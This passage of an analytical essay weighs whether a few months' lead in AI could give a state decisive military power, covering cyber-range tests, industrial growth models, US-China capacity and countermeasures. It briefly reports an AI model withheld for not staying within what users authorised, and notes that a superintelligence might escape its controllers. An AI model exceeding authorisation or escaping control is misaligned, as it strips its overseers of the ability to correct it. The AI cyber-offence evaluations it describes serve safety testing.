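| April | Weakly defended | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | Weakly defended | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| December | Hardened | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Hardened | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The count of twelve comes from Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, which also reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. The typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A newer model succeeded every time at a task an older one had always failed, so a fairly small lead can matter a great deal when a task requires a minimum level of capability. If a real attack were this quick, C would be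 well under a month.

A real attack would be harder. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human or AI defenders responded during the attack. The network was small, the goal was narrow, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The results also do not show that it could evade a capable security team. However, AISI regards them as a lower bound on what the models can do, and more computing power or a human helper might well improve them.

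Disarming a country's armed forces by cyberattack would also be much harder than breaking into one company's network, because the attack would have to succeed against many different systems at nearly the same moment, including some with no outside connection. Weisiger thinks AGI would have no reliable way across such an "air gap". That is a little too strong, since the Stuxnet computer worm reached an isolated Iranian enrichment plant around 2010, probably on a USB drive. But getting it there seems to have depended on people, who act much more slowly than software.

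Real cyberattacks have done much less damage than the phrase "disarming cyberattack" suggests. Weisiger notes that Russia has had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine but has not disabled the country. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. The attack in Britain disabled some online services for days, which is serious but does not stop an army from fighting.

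K may be short too. Haigh wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. According to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, the ability to find software flaws is likely to spread, and a Chinese company has reported significant progress with its own system. The leader would therefore have a reason to strike early, with a weapon it had never been able to test on the real target.

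### Planning, combat and persuasion

Better planning could also bring an advantage quickly, because a state can carry out a better plan with the forces it already has. Pruet and colleagues describe military "traps", moves that look attractive unless one looks far enough ahead. If one side can reliably look twelve decisions ahead and the other only eight, only the first can reliably set or avoid a trap that closes on the tenth. A small improvement in foresight could therefore produce a sudden jump in advantage.

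Weisiger replies that opponents in war learn to be unpredictable. Even the greatest intelligence imaginable will win only a third of its rock-paper-scissors games against someone who chooses at random. Even brilliant plans tend to be gambles. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on the French and British generals failing to see in time that the main attack was coming through the Ardennes. An AGI might have identified the best gamble available, but could not have made it safe. Traps are also harder to set in war, where missing information limits how far ahead anyone can usefully look, than in chess, where both players see the whole board. Still, much of war is supply and timing, and better planning would help with those without any need to outguess an enemy.

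Fast reactions in combat also have limits. Drone swarms under an AGI's control might overwhelm a local defence before its commanders could respond. But any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes an obvious target for the other, and Weisiger expects firepower between equals to be so heavy that no system would last long. The attacker would then depend on how fast its factories could replace the losses. AI well short of AGI would also provide many of the benefits of speed, so a rival without AGI might already have them.

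Persuasion needs no weapons. In his review, Kokotajlo pictures a company taking over the United States government rather than fighting it, through technology-enhanced lobbying and activism and "maybe some skullduggery". Weisiger doubts that any message could get officials, soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests, and thinks people who suspected AGI propaganda would resist harder. His objection is stronger for persuasion by a foreign enemy than by a domestic lobbyist, who can offer people things they want. But even very effective persuasion might take longer than the lead lasted, because elections and legislation have their own timetables.

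### How long organisations take

Outside these cases, an army has to absorb AI before it can gain much from it. The Cipher Brief, an outlet that covers national security, says this takes years, and calls the American lead of a few months over Chinese models "effectively meaningless" in military terms.

Slow adoption cancels a lead only if the follower adopts faster. If the United States were six months ahead in the laboratory and both armies took five years to adopt a system, the American army would still get it six months before the Chinese one. If China needed only four years, the Chinese army would get it six months before the American one. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, makes roughly this point to The Cipher Brief, saying that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys them fastest.

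Several national security leaders whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed also saw adoption as the deciding factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. The obstacles are mostly mundane, and Estes lists the need for clean data, secure places to run the software and clear rules about who may authorise what, as well as older systems that were not designed to work with AI.

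A state can be home to the leading AI developers and still have trouble using what they make, as the United States has in 2026. In January the Pentagon declared in a new strategy that moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly, but The Cipher Brief reports that its budget did not reflect this. The military can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so it cannot build them into weapons or rely on them where an enemy has cut communications. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified networks, but the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

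Civilian adoption is also patchy. The Cipher Brief cites Stanford University's AI Index for April 2026, which ranks the United States 24th in the world at 28%, behind Singapore at 61% and the United Arab Emirates at 54%. Pruet and colleagues estimate that about one in ten people worldwide were using large AI models in early 2026, which is fast uptake for a technology that hardly anyone had used four years earlier. But these figures count anyone who uses AI at all, and a firm whose staff ask a chatbot questions may have changed nothing else about how it works.

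### Time spent on safety

A leader may also choose to slow down. In late September 2026 OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company also briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after withholding the earlier model.

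A pause of P months makes the condition harder to meet:

C + P < L + K

A two-month pause would leave the leader planning a cyberattack with three months to spare instead of five. The estimates that The Cipher Brief cites put Chinese open models three to seven months behind the best American ones, so two months would be 29% to 67% of the lead. The actual loss was probably smaller, because OpenAI still had the withheld model and a delay in selling a system need not delay research by the same amount.

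A leader that pauses loses more ground when progress is faster. If capability doubles every four months, a two-month pause loses a factor of about 1.4 relative to a rival that continues. If it doubles every month, the same pause loses a factor of four, at a time when the systems are changing fastest and most need checking. A leader loses no ground to a rival that pauses too, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that pacing development would make sense. But pausing together would do little to preserve a lead over developers elsewhere who carried on.

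Aschenbrenner wants the leader to use some of its lead to make sure its systems are safe, and suggests that it might delay by six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to do so. He says that a two-year lead would leave time for this but a two-month lead would not. The leader could not also use those six months to pursue military superiority. A state with a two-year lead that delayed for six months would have 18 months left, while one with a four-month lead would end up two months behind.

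## Physical bottlenecks: from design to deployed force

A cyberattack can begin as soon as someone runs the software, but most weapons are physical objects. A design for a better missile or drone becomes a usable force only after experiments, a prototype, tests, tooling (making the moulds, jigs and machines for the factory), production, training and deployment. More intelligence could shorten all of these steps, some of them greatly, but the whole sequence would still take longer than a lead of a few months unless the physical work also became much faster.

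### From a demonstrator to a squadron

The F-35, an American stealth fighter, went through every step, and its main dates are public.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1996 | The Pentagon picks two companies to build demonstrators |
| October 2000 | Lockheed Martin's demonstrator, the X-35, first flies |
| October 2001 | Lockheed Martin wins the development contract |
| December 2006 | The first F-35 flies |
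| July 2007 | The Pentagon orders the first production aircraft |
| July 2011 | The first F-35 arrives at a training base in Florida |
| July 2015 | The Marine Corps declares its first squadron ready for combat |
| January 2017 | That squadron moves to Japan |
| April 2018 | Development flight tests end |
| March 2024 | The Pentagon approves full-rate production |

Almost 15 years passed between the demonstrator's first flight and a combat-ready squadron, even though the steps overlapped. The Pentagon began ordering production aircraft more than ten years before the development tests ended, and then had to pay to modify many of them.

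In the experimental stage, AI could choose the most informative experiments and replace some wind-tunnel runs with simulations. It could not accurately simulate a new material whose behavior nobody had measured, so engineers would still need some experiments. AI could save more time in the prototype stage. Six years passed between the first flights of the X-35 and the F-35, and engineers spent much of that time on design. In 2004 they had to rework the Marines' version, which lands vertically, because it was too heavy. AI might have caught the problem earlier, though workers would still have had to make the parts.

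Testing is harder to shorten, because its purpose is to find what the designers failed to predict. Pilots made more than 9,200 development flights in the F-35 over about 11 years. In 2010, engineers stressing the Marines' version on a ground rig found cracks in a bulkhead after about 1,500 hours of simulated flight, although the aircraft was supposed to last 8,000. Better predictions would reduce such surprises, and a leader that built more test aircraft could run more tests in parallel. AI could probably save the most time on software, which caused many of the F-35's delays.

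AI could also design the tooling and program the machines that cut it, perhaps in hours. Cutting it would take longer, and a factory without enough machines would have to wait for more. Production depends even less on new ideas. The 155-millimetre artillery shell is an old and simple weapon, but the United States took about three years after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine to raise monthly output from roughly 14,000 to 40,000. It was short of production lines and explosives, and better scheduling could only have made fuller use of what it had.

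Training might almost disappear for uncrewed weapons. A fighter pilot needs years of it, whereas software that can fly one drone can be copied to ten thousand. Mechanics and commanders would still have to learn what the new weapon can do. The last step, deployment, requires ships, fuel, spare parts and bases. AI can plan the loads and routes, but a cargo ship still needs weeks to cross the Pacific.

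The F-35's development was unusually slow, and much of the delay had little to do with physics. Wartime urgency can speed up development, at least for a much simpler fighter like the P-51 Mustang. Britain ordered it from an American company in spring 1940, and the prototype flew that October. The Royal Air Force first used the Mustang in combat in May 1942, so the steps after the prototype still took about a year and a half. Small drones made from commercial parts are much quicker to develop, and Ukrainian makers can change a design within weeks. A lead in AI would probably bring results sooner in cheap weapons like these than in crewed aircraft or submarines.

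In the earlier example of a drone fleet, the leader needed 36 months to field the fleet, but its rival would have a counter ready after 16. Suppose that 12 of the 36 months went on design, programming and paperwork, and that AI eliminated that time. The fleet would still take 24 months, so the leader would also have to cut the time for physical work by more than a third to field it before the counter was ready.

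### Thousands of small decisions

Organisations also add delays. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon imagines that AGI has a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work. Someone would still have to set up factories and production processes and make "a thousand tiny policy decisions". Turning the finished technology into an operational capability would then take thousands more decisions. The people making these decisions often have different goals and different information.

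The F-35 had to meet conflicting requirements from the start. Three American services and eight partner countries had a stake in it. The Marines wanted it to land vertically, the Navy needed it to operate from carriers, and the Air Force wanted neither capability. A more intelligent designer could have found better compromises, but could not have given them all everything they wanted.

Fearon also argues that there are hard limits on how well any system can combine many people's knowledge and preferences. He cites Arrow's theorem that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person's ranking always prevails. The theorem supports his point less well than the drone example does, because armies do let one person decide and the theorem does not cover how long a decision takes. The harder problem for a commander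 is that subordinates may hide bad news or exaggerate what they need. AI could reduce that problem by replacing many subordinates, if the commander trusted it enough.

Fearon accepts that in some fields, such as drugs and vaccines, solving a computational problem can have an effect almost immediately. But although Moderna settled the design of its covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, American regulators did not authorise it until December.

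The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument about the whole economy. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that it will change society gradually, as earlier inventions did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates four stages: the invention of a method, such as the large language model; the development of products that use it; the early use of those products; and the longer period in which people adapt to them. Each stage has its own speed limit. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* mentions three sources of delay: building products, changing how organisations work and dealing with regulation.

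Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to take decades, not months, to transform most fields, according to the magazine Prospect. Two of their examples are hospital systems for predicting conditions such as sepsis, which often failed in real use, and self-driving cars, which took longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road. Both show the gap between a model and a reliable product. They are less useful as a guide to war, because armies accept failures that a hospital cannot, and a cheap drone that misses one time in three may still be worth launching.

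Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, replies that slow adoption would only delay the effects of AGI. He argues that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few more years make little difference. He also expects AGI to spread more like an influx of skilled workers than like cars or trains. His first point is fair as a long-run economic forecast, but a delay of a few years is many times longer than a four-month lead and could prevent the leader from acting before its rivals caught up.

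### Robots that build robots

Physical bottlenecks would matter much less if AI could build its own factories and workers. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how this might happen in three stages.

| Stage | What does the physical work | Claimed speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People following instructions from AI | Physical output rises tenfold within a few years |
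| Fully autonomous robot factories | Robots, which also build more robots and factories | Doubles about once a year |
| Nanotechnology | Very small machines that can build almost any structure physics allows | Could eventually double in days or weeks |

In the first stage, AI would design better processes and tell each worker what to do next, so that people could do skilled jobs without years of training. This assumes that workers would follow the instructions and that the supply of machines and materials would keep up. The second stage assumes that AI can do all cognitive work and robots can do all physical jobs, but it requires no new physical technology. The third stage is much more speculative. Some bacteria can copy themselves in less than an hour, so very fast replication is physically possible, but nobody has built a general-purpose machine that copies itself nearly that fast.

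#### Where the one-year doubling time comes from

Binder has made the most detailed estimate for the second stage. He calculates the fastest rate at which the American economy could grow if it put all its output into more capacity. He uses government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with data on the equipment each one owns.

A simplified version with a single kind of machine shows the logic:

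growth rate = s · p − d

Here p is how much new machinery the existing machines can make in a year, as a share of the stock, s is the share of output that goes into new machinery, and d is the share of the stock that wears out each year. Suppose p is 80% and d is 10%. Binder says today's economy consumes four-fifths of its output, which makes s 0.2, so it would grow by 6% a year. If it reinvested everything, it would grow by 70%. Countries do not do this now because they would have nobody to staff the extra factories, but that limit would disappear if robots could do the work.

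In Binder's full model, output doubles roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. An economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. Even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computer chips would barely change the growth rate, because they make up a small part of total output. If one task in 20 still needed people, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, since people freed from the other tasks could do that one. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years.

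Binder estimates that the robots would also be cheap. One that cost $30,000 and replaced a worker paid $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked 24 hours a day. This estimate leaves out repairs and the cost of running the AI, and it assumes the robot works as well as the person it replaces. Robots can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but building a chip factory is far harder.

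#### The first doubling

The one-year figure applies to an economy already organised for growth. Today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but few robots, and it is short of the machine tools needed to make more robots. In Binder's model of the transition, total production takes several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

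This is much slower than the tenfold increase within a few years that Davidson and Hadshar expect from AI-directed labour alone. The estimates differ partly because Binder assumes no new technology, while Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to make workers and processes much more productive. Their figure depends on how much output AI can get from existing factories, which nobody has measured. Binder's is based on data about real industries, so it is the better guide to the first few years, though it could be too pessimistic if AI found much better production methods.

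Chip production may be harder to scale up than Binder's averages suggest. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the series that sets out his method, thought that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year could be difficult with present technology, although probably not difficult enough to prevent fairly fast growth. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) objected that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. The objection is fair, because input-output tables show whether an economy has enough steel and electricity to grow at a given rate, but not whether governments would permit that growth or whether robots would be good enough.

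Binder concludes from his model that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production, and therefore far more weapons of every kind. The arithmetic is right, but the actual lead in AI models is closer to four months, which would mean only about 1.26 times the production. Binder also assumes that both countries start with the same industrial capacity.

### American models and Chinese factories

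The United States leads in AI models, but China leads in most of what an industrial explosion would need at the start.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Almost 38,500 | 354,000 |
| Electricity in 2025 | 4,430 TWh generated | 10,360 TWh consumed |
| Average yearly growth in generating capacity, 2010–2025 | 1.7% | 9.7% |
| Machine tools | A much smaller producer than China | The world's largest producer, but weaker in the most precise machines |
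| Advanced AI chips | Designs most of them but relies heavily on factories in Taiwan | Struggles to make them in large numbers |

The robot figures come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that China accounted for 59% of the robots installed in factories worldwide in 2025. China had over 2 million factory robots in 2024, about twice as many as three years earlier, according to *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). Chinese companies now make more than half of the robots that China installs. Although China has far more factories than the United States, they are less automated on average. The trade site I-Connect007 gives IFR's figure of 166 robots for every 10,000 workers in China and ranks the United States higher.

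These robots are mostly arms that repeat programmed movements, so a large stock of them does not mean an industrial explosion has begun. IFR's *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026) forecasts that Chinese installations will grow by 5% to 10% a year until 2029. At 10%, they would take about seven years to double. The stock is better evidence that China has the suppliers and engineers to expand quickly if AI made robots much more useful.

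China's advantage in electricity is smaller than its official capacity figures suggest. *Chinas Stromerzeugungskapazität übersteigt erstmals vier Terawatt* (2026), from a Chinese state outlet, reports that capacity passed 4 terawatts in May 2026 and that the latest terawatt took about two years to add. Much of this capacity is solar and wind, which produce nothing without sun or wind. According to Global Times' *China's electricity generation capacity hits 4.04 billion kilowatts by end-June* (2026), the average Chinese generator ran for the equivalent of 1,392 hours at full power in the first half of 2026, or about a third of the time.

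Each country's actual electricity use is a better guide. China consumed about 2.3 times as much electricity in 2025 as the United States generated, based on figures in Antena 3's *China e prima țară din lume care a consumat peste 10.000 de miliarde de kWh* (2026) and Enerdata's *US electricity generation hits new record at 4,430 TWh in 2025* (2026). Chinese industry alone used 6,630 TWh, one and a half times total US generation. On Binder's schedule, the United States would need more than four years after AGI arrived to reach China's 2025 level.

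Binder expects machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, to be in short supply at the start of the build-out. China is the leading supplier of ordinary machine tools, and by most counts it makes around a third of the world's machine tools by value. But it still buys many of the most precise ones from Japan and Germany, so it could be short of the tools it needs to make its best engines or chips.

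Chips are the main exception to China's lead, and American companies could use their larger supply of compute to control more robots. But the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of their advanced chips, and although it has begun production in Arizona, most of its advanced factories are still in Taiwan. The United States also could not easily expand chip production alone, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

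#### How long a lead would have to be

The effect of unequal starting points can be added to the earlier formula. If both countries' production doubles every D months and the leader begins L months earlier, then

leader's production / rival's production = (leader's starting base / rival's starting base) · 2^(L/D)

The table applies this to the United States as leader and China as rival, with a doubling time of one year. It shows American production as a multiple of Chinese production once both are growing.

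| Measure of the starting base | No lead | Four-month lead | One-year lead | Two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal bases | 1 | 1.26 | 2 | 4 |
| Electricity | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 1.71 |
| Yearly robot installations | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

With a four-month lead, the United States would still produce less than China on either measure. To match China, it would need a lead of about 15 months if electricity is the right measure, and more than three years if robot installations are. Neither is a measure of weapons, and a country with better designs might need fewer of them. The calculation also assumes that production in both countries doubles at the same rate from the first day, which ignores the slow start that Binder predicts.

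Allies would narrow the gap but not close it. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany together installed about 130,000 robots in 2025, a little over a third of China's total. Japan and Germany would also supply the precise machine tools that China still imports, but the United States would have to persuade them to give its build-out priority over their own.

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether a country could lose the race to AGI and still achieve industrial dominance, and why authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in industrial growth. One possible reason is that they can more easily hold down consumption and override objections to new factories and power lines. China already invests about 40% of its national income, roughly twice the American share, and in Binder's model the share a country reinvests strongly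 affects how fast it grows. China could take full advantage of its high investment rate only if it obtained AI good enough to run the factories. If it did so within months of the United States, its larger industrial base would probably matter more than the delay.

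## Countermeasures: who wins the contest of move and reply

A country that cannot match the leader's production can try to make what the leader produces less useful. The leader will then look for an answer, and the exchange continues. In the Second World War, German radar guided night fighters and guns towards British bombers. On the night of 24 July 1943, British crews attacking Hamburg dropped foil-backed paper strips that filled the German radar screens with false echoes, and lost only 12 of 791 aircraft. By early 1944 many German night fighters carried a new radar with a longer wavelength, which the strips did not affect. That July a German crew landed one of these fighters at an English airfield by mistake, and the British soon cut longer strips to jam the new radar.

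Both sides had foreseen much of this. Britain had the strips ready in 1942 but held them back for over a year, fearing that Germany would copy them and blind British radar. Germany had tested similar strips and held them back for the same reason. This foresight delayed the countermeasure but gave neither side a lasting advantage.

### Preparing the answer in advance

Those who think AGI would break this cycle expect the leader to use foresight better. Their argument has three steps:

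1. Before the leader fields a weapon, its AI works out how a rival could reply.
2. The AI designs an answer to each reply, and the leader builds the answers.
3. The rival spends months on a countermeasure that is already obsolete when it enters service.

A simple formula shows how much this would be worth. Let W be the number of months a weapon works before the rival fields a reply, and F the number of months it then fails while the leader develops an answer. If the leader has the right answer ready with probability q, the share of the time in which its weapon works is

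W / (W + (1 − q)F)

If W and F are both 12 months, a leader with no foresight has a working weapon 50% of the time. That rises to 77% with q at 0.7 and to 100% with perfect foresight. So the dispute is largely about how close AGI could bring q to 1.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon complains that such discussions can turn into Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* in which players make up the rules as they go. If a sceptic says that rivals could disconnect their weapons from outside networks, an advocate can reply that the AI would extort the officers in charge. No countermeasure is good enough if advocates can assume that AGI has any ability physics allows. Fearon therefore asks what even superintelligence could not do, or would struggle to do. He cites *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), in which Edward Geist and Alvin Moon of RAND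 discuss limits set by physics and by computational complexity (the amount of computation a problem requires).

### Random choices

In Fearon's simplest example, a general who privately flips a coin to choose where to attack is as hard to predict as someone who plays rock-paper-scissors at random. An AI would lack the measurements to calculate how the coin will land, so it could not know which attack to expect, at least until the general gives the order.

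A weaker side can gain a lot this way. Suppose it must send a supply convoy along one of two roads, and the leader has one ambush team, which destroys any convoy it meets. The table shows how many tons of supplies arrive.

| | Leader ambushes the coast road | Leader ambushes the mountain road |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy takes the coast road | 0 | 100 |
| Convoy takes the mountain road | 50 | 0 |

If the leader can predict the choice, nothing arrives. If the convoy instead takes the coast road with probability p, an average of 50(1 − p) tons arrives when the leader ambushes the coast road, and 100p when it ambushes the mountain road. These are equal when p is 1/3, and about 33 tons arrive on average whichever road the leader ambushes. The leader could know all of this, including the value of p, and still do no better. The convoy takes the better road less often because that is the road the leader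 most wants to block.

More resources would help the leader where more intelligence does not. With a second ambush team, it could block both roads. It could also watch the roads and move its team after the convoy had left. If moving the team worked four times in five when it had started on the wrong road, the average delivery would fall from 33 tons to about 7. Randomising therefore protects a choice only if the enemy cannot see it in time to react.

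### Missing and misleading information

Fearon also doubts that AGI could predict events that depend on very many interactions, such as whether the United States and China will go to war in 2028. Such events are hard to predict partly because small errors can grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days. A more intelligent forecaster could make better use of the measurements but could not make them more precise by thinking.

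In war the enemy also tampers with information, so reports may be planted as well as mistaken. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Herbert Lin, 2025) reviews Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, which argues that computers cannot be relied on to lift the "fog of war". An analyst needs a theory of which reports to ignore, and more reports of the same doubtful quality may not provide one. American commanders have been too optimistic about this before. Lin recalls that in 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that early in the 21st century it would become possible to find and target anything moving on the Earth's surface.

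AI could make deception easier as well as harder. An article in War on the Rocks describes hypothetical "fog of war machines", automated planners that work out how best to mislead an enemy. Programs that detect fakes need genuine examples for comparison, so a state could confuse them by adding the telltale flaws of a fake to its own genuine radio traffic. A more capable AI might still notice a difference that the deceiver had overlooked, but it could not recover one that the deceiver had completely removed from the data.

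### Problems too large to compute

Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that faster computers hardly help. If a method needs 2^n steps to deal with n objects, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more objects in the same time. The computer scientist Toby Walsh points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that even exponential improvements in performance cannot keep up with problems whose difficulty grows faster still. Geist applies the same reasoning to the battlefield. According to Lin, each extra sensor report can rule out some false pictures of what is happening, but it also adds to the work of finding the true one. The answer is useless if it arrives after the targets have moved.

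How much this matters in practice depends on the problem. Suppose a satellite photographs 60 identical trucks twice, an hour apart. There are more ways to pair the trucks across the two pictures than there are atoms in the observable universe, but a standard algorithm finds the most plausible pairing in well under a second without checking them all. Matching three pictures at once is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Tracking programs often still work, because most vehicles are far enough apart for an approximate method to distinguish them.

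*10 quick takes about AGI*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and denies that complexity theory says anything practical about the limits of AI. The post argues that the theory's results mainly concern fully general methods applied to ever larger problems, whereas an AI needs to solve only the cases it meets. Lin similarly concedes that Geist's argument strictly applies only to the worst possible battlefield. Walsh accepts that AI often relies on shortcuts, but notes that for some classes of problem no shortcut gives even a roughly correct answer.

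The post is right that a theorem about the worst case does not show that AGI would fail in a typical one. It is less convincing about war, because the enemy can deliberately create hard cases. Truck drivers who know about the satellite can bunch together, change places under a bridge and mix with decoys. The value of an approximate answer also depends on the leader's aim. Finding half the trucks might be enough to win a battle, but not for a state that had to destroy all of them at once.

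### Operations that work the first time or not at all

An air-traffic system is extremely complex, but its operators run it every day and can correct what goes wrong. Fearon contrasts this with a disarming attack, which would happen once. If the attack had a thousand steps that all had to succeed, and each was 99.9% reliable, it would succeed only about 37% of the time. For a 90% chance of success, each step could fail no more than about once in 10,000 attempts. To be 95% confident that a step was that reliable, the leader would need to test it about 30,000 times without a failure.

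If every step of the thousand-step attack had a backup that failed independently, the attack would succeed about 99.9% of the time. But a backup does not help if it fails for the same reason as the original, as both might if the attacker were wrong about the enemy's defences. Fearon adds that it would be very hard to tell whether an AI's forecasts of such an event were better than earlier ones or seriously misleading, since there would be no real cases to check them against.

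The defender has an advantage because it usually knows the weaknesses of its own systems better than the attacker does. As Lin explains, the defender can test countermeasures against a simulated attack, while the attacker has to plan without knowing which ones it will meet. This advantage is smaller if the leader's AI has broken into the defender's computers and copied the plans.

### Winning with imperfect predictions

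None of these limits prevents the more intelligent side from winning. A commenter on the LessWrong post *superintelligence is not omniscience* observes that people have reached the Moon and survived in Antarctica. They presumably did so by learning the regularities in their surroundings, and they did not need to predict everything.

Small advantages also accumulate. Suppose better predictions let the leader win 55% of engagements instead of half. Over 100 equally important and independent engagements, the leader would have about an 82% chance of winning the majority, and over 1,000 the chance would be about 99.9%. Unpredictability thus protects a rival much better against one decisive blow than against a long campaign. But a long campaign also gives the rival time to obtain equally good AI.

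The formula for a working weapon shows that answering a rival's reply quickly can make up for failing to predict it. Suppose the rival picks at random from ten equally good replies, and the leader can prepare for only three. Then q is 0.3, and with W and F both at 12 months, the weapon works 59% of the time. If the leader's AI cut F to two months, the weapon would work about 90% of the time, with no improvement in prediction. If the rival's AI also cut W to two months, the figure would return to 59%. The leader gains from speed only if it speeds up more than its rival does, or finds an answer that works against several replies at once.

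### Cheap counters and costly systems

A rival can keep up with a richer leader if its countermeasures are cheap enough. With a tenth of the leader's budget, it can do so by neutralising each weapon for less than a tenth of what the weapon cost.

The war in Ukraine has moved this ratio in both directions. Russia's long-range attack drones cost tens of thousands of dollars each, while a Patriot missile that can shoot one down costs about four million. Ukraine could not afford to use Patriots against large numbers of drones, so its engineers developed small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each, less than the drones they target.

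Cheap counters tend to work when a costly system depends on something an enemy can easily block or fake, and when its owner cannot change the system quickly. The War on the Rocks article suggests that good enough deception could render useless sensor systems worth billions of dollars, because neither people nor AI could make sense of the data they collected. A leader in AI might avoid this by building cheap weapons itself. It could also change the weapons' software overnight, while a rival with a physical counter would have to modify or replace every device.

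#### More investment on both sides

AI may also change the contest by letting both sides do much more of what they already do. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied this in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), using simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through software flaws. In both models, growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later. In the invasion model, a small army cannot guard a long border, so an invader can concentrate its forces and go through a gap. Once both armies are large enough, the defender can cover the whole border.

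The software case is similar. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find any given flaw with probability p. The defender immediately repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, so each flaw is usable with probability p(1 − p).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of usable flaws | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
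|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9% |

If AI raised both sides' ability to find flaws from 10% to 99%, attackers would be more dangerous partway through the rise, but defenders would be safer by the end. A leader that wanted to use those flaws as a weapon would have to do so before then.

A gap between the two sides' AI changes this less than one might expect. If the attacker finds 99% of the flaws and the defender finds 90%, the attacker has about one usable flaw on average, hardly more than when both find 90%. The result depends mostly on how many flaws the defender misses. This assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, which is doubtful because the leader's AI might find a whole class of flaws that the rival's AI could not detect at all. In the British tests of 2026, an older model never broke into a network that a newer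 one broke into every time. Defenders also repair many flaws late or never, especially in hospitals and power stations that run old software.

### Sabotaging the leading project

Instead of answering the leader's weapons one after another, a rival could attack the AI project that designs them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect this to produce a standoff that they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Their reasoning is as follows:

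1. A state that alone had superintelligence could threaten the survival of the others, and so could a superintelligence that escaped its control.
2. Rival powers will therefore not accept a large disadvantage in AI.
3. They can disable a threatening project, by covertly degrading its training runs or by physically damaging its data centres.
4. Because every state knows this, none dares to make an open bid for a monopoly.

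If this is right, nobody would get far enough ahead to test whether AGI can break the cycle of countermeasures.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND repeats the main objections that he and two colleagues made to the idea in an earlier commentary. One is that neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is persuasive about destroying a whole industry, but less so about covert sabotage of one training run, which might delay the leader by a few months and would be hard to trace. If a rival four months behind set the leader back by six, it would be two months ahead, and the former leader would then have the same reason to sabotage it.

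Mazarr also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance each year of being on the verge of a decisive breakthrough, and intelligence services would notice a real one 90% of the time but raise a false alarm in 5% of other years. Only about 27% of their alarms would be genuine. A government that attacked on every alarm would usually be responding to a false one, while a government that waited for better evidence might wait too long. The threat of attack could also speed up the race, since a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked might be able to prevent the attack.

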